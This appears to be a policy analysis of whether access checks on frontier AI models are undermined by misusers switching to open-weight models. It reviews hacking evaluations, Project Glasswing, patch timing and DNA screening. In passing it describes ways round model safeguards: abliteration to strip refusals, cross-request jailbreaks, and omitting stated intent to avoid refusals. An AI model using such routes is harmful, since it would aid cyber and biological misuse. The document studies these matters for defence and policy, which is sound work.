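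Suppliers determine how long a restriction works. Methamphetamine was scarce and more expensive for months, then became available again without any effort by users, because the higher price rewarded whoever found a new source first. Anyone who can supply dangerous AI capabilities to people the main providers turn away stands to gain in a similar way.

### Which AI misusers would give up

The gun and paracetamol studies give some reason to hope that friction would stop impulsive misusers of AI, but the comparison is uncertain. These misusers may find a substitute faster than an impatient gun buyer could, because switching to another company's chatbot takes about a minute. Friction then helps only if that chatbot also refuses or is too weak to be useful. Most serious attacks with AI also take days of work, so many impulsive misusers would give up even without a waiting period, and a provider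 shouldn't assume that its waiting period stopped all of them.

Unskilled but persistent misusers are harder to predict. Their motive lasts, like that of people who switched from OxyContin to heroin, but their substitute is less close because they depend on a strong model. Chen and Yang's experiment suggests that some of them won't take up even a free alternative because they don't know where to find it or what it can do, and that they need to learn this only once. A forum post with clear instructions, or a paid service running a model without safeguards, could have the same effect on them as temporary encouragement had on the students.

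Organised criminal groups, like the methamphetamine producers, have a lasting financial motive and can pay someone to get around the friction, so it might disrupt them for a while without stopping them. The Czech experience suggests it could also strengthen them, if less organised misusers drop out or become their customers. A provider that wants more than a brief interruption would have to keep finding and closing new routes around its checks.

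No actor in these studies resembles a state. A state can run open-weight models or train its own, so whether friction sends it elsewhere makes little difference to what it can do.

### Where the comparison fails

OxyContin misusers moved to a more dangerous drug, but AI misusers who leave a leading model will usually move to a less capable one. Harm could therefore fall even if all of them switched, provided the leading model's safeguards had been stopping little of their misuse. The OxyContin case is good evidence that determined people switch, but it gives little indication of whether switching would increase or reduce harm from AI overall.

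The substitutes in these studies also changed slowly. A VPN changes little from year to year, whereas AI developers release better open-weight models every few months. A misuser who gives up today because the alternative is too weak may try again later, even if the guarded model's rules stay the same.

Displacement could easily be larger for AI than these studies suggest, because an AI provider's rules apply only to its own customers, while laws on guns and medicines apply to every licensed seller in a state or country. A misuser who gets a working attack tool out of a guarded model can also copy it for thousands of others, whereas one buyer's gun doesn't arm everyone else who had to wait. If the tool is copied, the number of misusers the provider turned away matters less.

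The most serious difference is in how harm is distributed. Each death in the gun and paracetamol studies was a separate event, so a law that stopped one attempt in six saved roughly one life in six. With biological weapons especially, one capable person might do more harm than all other misusers together. Suppose 99 misusers would each cause 1 unit of harm and one would cause 10,000. Friction that makes 60 of the 99 give up, but doesn't affect the most dangerous person, reduces total harm from 10,099 to 10,039, or by 0.6%. A measure with only a 10% chance of stopping the most dangerous person, and no effect on anyone else, reduces expected harm by 1,000 units, nearly 17 times as much.

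The person who could do the most harm is also likely to be skilled, patient and well informed about alternatives. In the other fields, the people who switched had these traits. A study like that of Luca and colleagues couldn't show whether friction stops such a person. They could compare deaths in different states before and after a law because they had 45 years of data, but that method can't estimate a 10% reduction in the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened.

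## How far unguarded AI models lag, and what the delay is worth

A misuser who leaves a guarded AI model usually ends up with a weaker one, and the size of the difference determines how much harm they can still do, which was h in the earlier calculation. Governments have measured this difference most carefully for hacking, by giving the same tasks to open-weight models and to closed ones, whose developers don't release the parameters. They usually express it as a lag, the number of months between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that matches it.

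Another argument for friction is that it only has to delay misusers. Even if open-weight models always catch up, defenders who get the best closed models first can spend the intervening months fixing flaws.

### The British comparison of July 2026

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, performed about as well as the leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

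One part of the test had 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak cipher. Eighteen suited people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suited people with one to three years in the field, 19 suited people with three to ten, and 8 suited people with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text, often shorter than a word) per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the best models of four months earlier at all four levels of difficulty. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

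In the other part, the models attacked simulated company networks. The main one, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

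AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. It also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it failed to keep track of a long project. The answer would matter for displacement, because an expert could correct a model that had lost track, whereas an unskilled misuser might not notice the problem.

The open-weight models were much cheaper. A full run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both always solved, the costs were $12.50 and $0.28. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI did not run the open-weight models on the developers' own services, so actual costs may differ.

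AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. Its networks had no human defenders, and it didn't penalize the models for setting off alarms. It also warns that the results apply only to hacking and don't predict how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that had made unusually large gains in April.

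A model that lags by only a few months can still be much less capable. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agrees in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that GLM-5.2's hacking skills resembled those of Opus 4.6, released four months before. But CAISI also compared it with newer models on ExploitBench, in which a model tries to build attacks from 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and is scored on the share of possible milestones it reaches. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, Opus 4.8 38.1%, GPT-5.5 40.7% and Mythos Preview 57.2%. GLM-5.2 was therefore far behind the best closed models on the day it came out.

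### What the open models refuse

Misuse also depends on whether the model will help. CAISI gave 30 clearly malicious requests to GLM-5.2, which refused most of them, even with publicly known jailbreaks added. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which asked for working attack code without stating a harmful purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did.

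SaferAI, a safety non-profit, found even less resistance in GLM-5.2, which refused none of the group's offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. The two findings on hacking are compatible if GLM-5.2 mainly reacts to stated bad intentions, which a misuser can leave out.

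Even a model that refused everything would soon stop refusing once its weights were public, because a technique called abliteration alters the weights to suppress refusals. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Anthropic did this to GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, and that the altered version could still do most of its normal work.

Most capability comparisons leave out the effect of safeguards. CAISI and AISI switch off the safeguards that run alongside American models when testing their capabilities, because they want to know the most a closed model could do. A misuser without verified access doesn't get that version. If Opus 4.7 refuses a request and GLM-5.2 complies, GLM-5.2 is more useful to that person despite being weaker, and they may be better off after switching to it.

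Closed models aren't secure either. The Next Web reports that the research group FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro that worked across many kinds of request. xAI and Google can at least repair the safeguards once they learn of a jailbreak.

### Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and the newest closed models

Two weeks after CAISI finished evaluating GLM-5.2, another Chinese model had overtaken it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shortly before its weights became public. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the attack's 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed all 32 in one of its ten attempts. On ExploitBench it scored 32%, but it never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target.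 The best models reached that outcome on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

GLM-5.3 followed in August. In Anthropic's test on the same Chrome flaws, it built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. That would put an open-weight model level with Mythos Preview about four months after Anthropic announced it. On another Anthropic benchmark, GLM-5.3 took control of the target program in 4% of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did.

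The success rates are hard to compare across laboratories. Mythos Preview's rate was 56 in 410, or about 14%, whereas in the joint British and American assessment the best models achieved full control on nearly half of the flaws. The assessments may have used different models, settings and ways of counting. Anthropic also competes with Z.ai and argues publicly that open weights are dangerous, so an independent check would be useful.

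Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress, combines many hacking benchmarks into an index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses it to place GLM-5.3 where the best closed models had been 6 to 7 months earlier. So the lag hasn't obviously continued to shrink since AISI's measurement.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed models it matched |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's narrow tasks | 4 months older |
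| V4-Pro | AISI's narrow tasks | 5 months older |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's simulated networks | Just under 7 months older |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's hacking benchmarks | About 4 months older |
| GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's test on Chrome flaws | About 4 months older |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch's hacking index | 6–7 months older |

The open-weight model came closer still in a comparison by Vals, a company that evaluates AI models. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian account of a WIRED article, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol with Daybreak access achieved about 81% of the goals in two simulated company networks, and a DeepSeek model achieved 73%. In the harder network, where the attacker had to move from one company into another, the OpenAI model scored 27 out of 31 and the DeepSeek model scored 21. An attempt cost $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model and $2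 to $3 with DeepSeek. Two scenarios are too few to establish a general gap, but an applicant refused Daybreak access would make this same comparison.

In December 2026, AISI published results for closed models on a harder target, Zero Energy, a simulated network with modern protections and no planted route for the attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

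AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The result still shows that unguarded and guarded models are both improving. Once open-weight models match Mythos Preview, access checks on it no longer prevent much, but checks on a newer model may.

### What a lag means for a misuser

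A lag in months doesn't translate directly into h, but Kimi K3's results on The Last Ones allow a rough estimate. It completed 17 steps, about 60% of the 28.5 completed by the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one run out of ten, about 15% of the rate of the most capable closed models on the market, which finished six or seven. Which figure to use depends on the crime. A thief may find something worth stealing halfway through a network, but someone who wants to shut the whole company down needs to complete the last step.

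In the earlier example, the guarded service already stopped half of all misuse, 60% of misusers left, and 80% of those who left switched. If h is 0.6, friction prevents 0.6 × (0.5 − 0.48), or 0.012 units of harm per misuser, which is almost nothing. If h is 0.15, it prevents 0.228. Both values of h come from the same ten runs, so whether the policy barely works or works well depends on how those runs are read.

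h is higher when an attacker can easily retry. If each run has an independent one-in-ten chance of success, ten runs give a 65% chance of at least one success, about the same as a single run with the best closed model. Retrying is harder on real networks, because failed attempts set off alarms and a defender can respond after the first. A stronger model therefore helps most against well-monitored targets and least against neglected ones, where an attacker can keep trying.

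Public records of which models misusers choose are skewed toward hosted models, because developers publish reports of misuse they detect on their own services. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page, for instance, points to cases in which people used AI for surveillance and conventional weapons development. It adds that the open-weight models Anthropic tested on related tasks mostly fall between its Sonnet and Mythos models, which is often still capable enough to be worrying. Developers can't detect misuse on computers they don't run, so even a hundred published cases involving hosted models wouldn't show that misusers prefer them. Investigators who seize a suspect's computer could see which model was installed on it, but they would have to record this routinely for anyone to count the cases.

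### Differential access and Project Glasswing

Differential access means deliberately giving defenders more or earlier use of a dangerous capability than attackers get. The aim is only a relative advantage, because no access rule will keep capable attackers away from AI for good. They can use open-weight models or steal closed ones, and states can build their own.

How strictly a developer should limit access depends on the capability. For a low-risk tool, the developer encourages as many defenders as possible to adopt it, perhaps with discounts or training. For a riskier one, it checks customers' identities and controls which functions each can use. It gives the most dangerous capabilities only to a handful of defenders, chosen by how many other people depend on their work and whether they can keep the capability safe. These two criteria often conflict. A small water company may be vital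 to a town but have no staff who could secure a powerful hacking model. The developer can instead give the model to a security firm that tests the water company's systems on the company's behalf.

A rule that keeps a model from attackers and defenders alike leaves defenders worse off once attackers find an equivalent, because the flaws will still be unfixed. The success of a differential access programme therefore depends on how much defenders do with their access as well as how many misusers it keeps out.

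Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the largest attempt at differential access so far. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it to selected organisations instead of the public. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic did this in large part because the model could turn flaws into complete attacks, which worried the company more than the model's ability to find them. The first partners included Amazon's cloud business, Google, Microsoft, Apple, NVIDIA and the security company CrowdStrike, along with more than 40 other organisations, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a post on Hugging Face's forum. Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits and $4 million for open-source security foundations. The choice of partners makes sense because fixing a flaw in Windows or the iPhone protects hundreds of millions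 of people without requiring them to apply for access.

The best available estimate of the results is second-hand, from a social-media post reproduced by Mediafax. The post describes a paper that compared 13 large American companies in Glasswing with 267 Chinese technology companies, which couldn't join. The 13 disclosed about 120% more flaws than expected, or about 36 more per company each month on a base of 29. Monthly discoveries by the companies' own security staff rose from about 4 to 32. Independent bug hunters who had worked on those companies' software moved to other companies' products, so some of the benefit may have spread.

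Anthropic picked the partners, and they differ from Chinese technology companies in many ways. When the researchers compared the partners with 26 large companies outside China instead, the gain shrank to about 40%. This is the safer figure, though it could be too low if some of those companies had strong AI tools of their own. Both figures count disclosed flaws, and a company normally discloses a flaw when it has a fix. They don't measure how many customers installed the fixes, or how many flaws the partners had found but not yet repaired.

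Z.ai's public register of flaws suggests how large that backlog can get. *GLM-5.3*, an article on the model's training and tests, reports that on 18 August the register listed 2,436 findings in 269 open-source projects. Only 53 had been disclosed, and the other 2,383 were still under embargo. The register combines the work of several companies and universities, so it doesn't show how many flaws one model found. But when flaws are found this fast, the maintainers who have to check and repair each one become the bottleneck. More access to a model that finds flaws won't help them much unless it also writes good fixes.

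### Whether defenders can patch in time

A head start is worth having only if defenders finish enough of the work before it ends. Let L be the lag in months, s the time defenders need to get access, find a flaw and write a fix, and k the time it takes for half of the remaining vulnerable systems to install it. The share of systems still exposed when an equally capable open-weight model arrives is

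2^(−(L − s)/k)

as long as L is longer than s. The table uses invented values of s and k, with lags from AISI's range and from the top of its range for 2025.

| Defenders | 4-month lag | 7-month lag | 10-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick (s = 2, k = 2) | 50% exposed | 18% | 6% |
| Quick, after a three-week wait for access (s = 2.7, k = 2) | 64% | 23% | 8% |
| Slow to install (s = 2, k = 6) | 79% | 56% | 40% |

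Shortening the lag from ten months to four leaves quick defenders with eight times as many exposed systems. A three-week review, about the minimum for the small testing firm described earlier, takes up about a sixth of a four-month lag. For organisations that are slow to install updates, such as a hospital with old equipment, even ten months is far too short, and funding new equipment would help more than stricter checks on the model.

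The lag overstates the time available in one respect. When developers fix a flaw in open-source software, anyone can see the code change before users receive it. Epoch AI tested whether an open-weight model could exploit that interval. *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a Russian news article about the study, reports that GLM-5.3 produced a working attack on each of the six versions of the Firefox browser released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack took 12 to 48 hours to produce, and the article puts the cost at $1,000. Epoch told Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and an update on 27 October fixed the flaw that had let the attack escape the browser's protective isolation.

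The same approach failed on Chrome even after Epoch had spent about $100,000, though a better model might succeed. The Firefox result means that an attacker with a weaker model can use a stronger model's discoveries. If a Glasswing partner uses Mythos to find a subtle flaw and publishes the fix before delivering it to users, an attacker with an open-weight model may only need to understand the fix. Epoch recommended two measures to software developers that don't require restricting access to a model: shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, and not fixing several flaws at the same time if an attacker could combine them.

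Nathan Lambert, who writes about open-weight models, argued in the autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if misusers had got Mythos Preview on the first day. GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, its weights had been public for over a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He expected existing dangers to accelerate and cause more incidents, but he did not expect a new kind of danger. If he is right, a few months of delay would prevent only a few months of somewhat higher crime, and it would be hard to justify much friction for that.

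*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) responds to a wave of serious flaws that people had started to call "Black October". By the end of October, Lambert mostly stood by his view but was less sure of it and admitted to being nervous. One of his better arguments is that an exploit is only one stage of an attack. To use the Firefox flaw, a criminal would also need to get victims to visit a malicious website, and then profit from the stolen files. This is reassuring about beginners but much less so about established gangs, which are likelier to have these other stages in place already.

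The October disclosures don't settle the dispute, because attackers may have already used any given flaw or defenders may have found it first. A successful Glasswing would also produce a long list of serious flaws. Lambert reads reports of overworked security teams as a sign that the system is responding.

### How the alternatives can be slowed down

Developers of open-weight models can lengthen the lag themselves. Moonshot removed hacking-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, saying it aimed not to release weights that would push hacking capability beyond what already existed. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0% in the company's own test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Nobody outside Moonshot had confirmed the result, and the restricted model was still better at hacking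 than its predecessor. The Chinese government had also just proposed export controls that would ban AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools for finding vulnerabilities.

Moonshot's measure lowers h for everyone who switches, which no identity check at Anthropic or OpenAI can do. It also hurts honest defenders, who lose the same skills. Closed developers can affect the lag indirectly by making it harder for rivals to train on their models' answers. Anthropic accused Moonshot and two other companies of using fraudulent accounts for such training. If this copying speeds up open-weight models, the checks that prevent it lengthen the lag, even though they turn away no criminals.

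Some friction also comes from the hardware. *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, holding the model in memory would take twenty NVIDIA H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes each. GLM-5.2 would need six. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented cloud servers with H200s and newer chips, and a company that rents out such chips can ask its customers who they are.

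In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Egan and Heim proposed that cloud companies verify customers buying very large amounts of computing power, keep records and report high-risk cases to the government. The proposal was mainly about people who train advanced models. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, so a threshold set for training would miss nearly everyone who has downloaded Kimi K3. A threshold low enough to catch them would also catch many ordinary businesses.

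In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and to report those who train large AI models that could assist cyberattacks. The proposal isn't binding unless the department makes it final. The reporting requirement came from Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Even a final rule would not cover American customers, or foreign cloud companies that don't resell American services.

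Smaller models weaken this kind of friction further. Anthropic gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a reduced version of GLM-5.3, public information about two known flaws, one in Chrome. The model combined them into a working exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention, for $20.40. Exploiting these known flaws was much easier than finding new ones, and Anthropic's researchers were skilled. But if small models keep improving, a check on rented hardware will apply only to people who want the best open-weight model.

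### Biology and the physical step

A misuser with a finished exploit needs only a computer to run it, but a biological plan still requires someone to obtain materials and equipment and do difficult laboratory work. Other people can ask questions at each of those steps, and switching to an open-weight model doesn't let a misuser skip them.

We also know less about the lag in biology. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its hacking results. SaferAI put GLM-5.2 a few months behind the leading closed models on biology tasks, but CAISI measured only how often the model answered sensitive questions and how much detail it gave. It did not measure whether the answers were correct, and a confident wrong answer might slow down an unskilled misuser.

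Companies that make DNA to order are the best-known checkpoint. They can screen customers by confirming that the buyer is a real person at a real institution with a plausible need. They can also screen orders by comparing the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins and having an expert review any match. Customer screening is much like the identity checks for AI models, except that a DNA company also has a delivery address because it ships a physical product. The company also knows exactly what it would be shipping, while an AI provider has to guess what a customer will be able to do with an answer.

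American policy has relied more on purchasing power than on direct legal duties. A White House framework of April 2024 required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework. This kind of rule gives companies a strong commercial reason to screen, but a company that can do without those customers can ignore it.

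Tests of screening have produced mixed results. Edison, Toner and Esvelt, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported in 2024 that nearly all the companies they approached had filled orders that screening should have stopped. In 2025 Wittmann and colleagues, in a project led by Microsoft, found that AI-designed variants of dangerous proteins could get past screening software. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the variants most likely to work. The 2024 result mainly reflects companies' failure to screen carefully, which a law could improve without any advance in technology. The 2025 result shows how well the software performs when companies do screen carefully.

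Better screening of DNA orders would make it matter less if people switch from a closed AI model to an open-weight one. If screening stopped half of all dangerous projects, wherever the plans came from, it would halve the harm done by people who switched as well as by those who stayed. Access checks on a closed model can't stop the people who switched. Screening won't stop someone who doesn't need to order DNA, so it doesn't justify removing checks on biological questions, but it does give reason to doubt that strict checks on one company's model are the best use of additional money.

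Delay also has a different value for biological threats than for software flaws, which disappear from a system once someone installs the fix. No comparable fix can make a population safe from a new pathogen in four months, and a lag of that length would change little unless governments used it for specific work, such as closing gaps in screening or preparing vaccines. But if the harm could be catastrophic, each month in which fewer people can cause it has value even if nobody prepares.

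### Measuring what the delay buys

For hacking, Glasswing's partners already have most of the data needed. For every serious flaw found with Mythos Preview, they could report when they found it, when they fixed it, and when half of their users had installed the fix. Comparing those dates with the release date of GLM-5.3's weights would give real values of s and k to replace the invented ones above. If most users had the fixes by late August, the restricted release achieved its purpose. If most of the flaws were still unfixed, another month of vetting would have achieved little, and the money would have done more good if it had gone to maintainers.

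Researchers would also need to know how much attacks increase once an open-weight model catches up. They could take flaws of similar severity, some that defenders fixed during the lag and some that they didn't, and compare attacks on each group before and after the model's release. A sharp rise limited to the unfixed flaws would suggest that the delay had protected people. If attacks hardly changed in either group, Lambert's first opinion would look right. Such a study would be far more convincing if incident responders recorded, whenever the evidence allowed, which model an attacker had used.

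Biology has no such stream of incidents, so the nearest substitute is a controlled trial in which people without laboratory experience attempt harmless tasks about as difficult as the dangerous ones. Some would use the best closed model, some the best open-weight model, and some only the internet. If the two AI groups did equally well, the lag in biology would be worth very little, whatever the benchmarks indicated. If only the closed-model group did better than the internet group, access checks would be keeping unskilled misusers from help they couldn't yet get elsewhere. Repeating the trial with each major open-weight release would show when that stopped being true.
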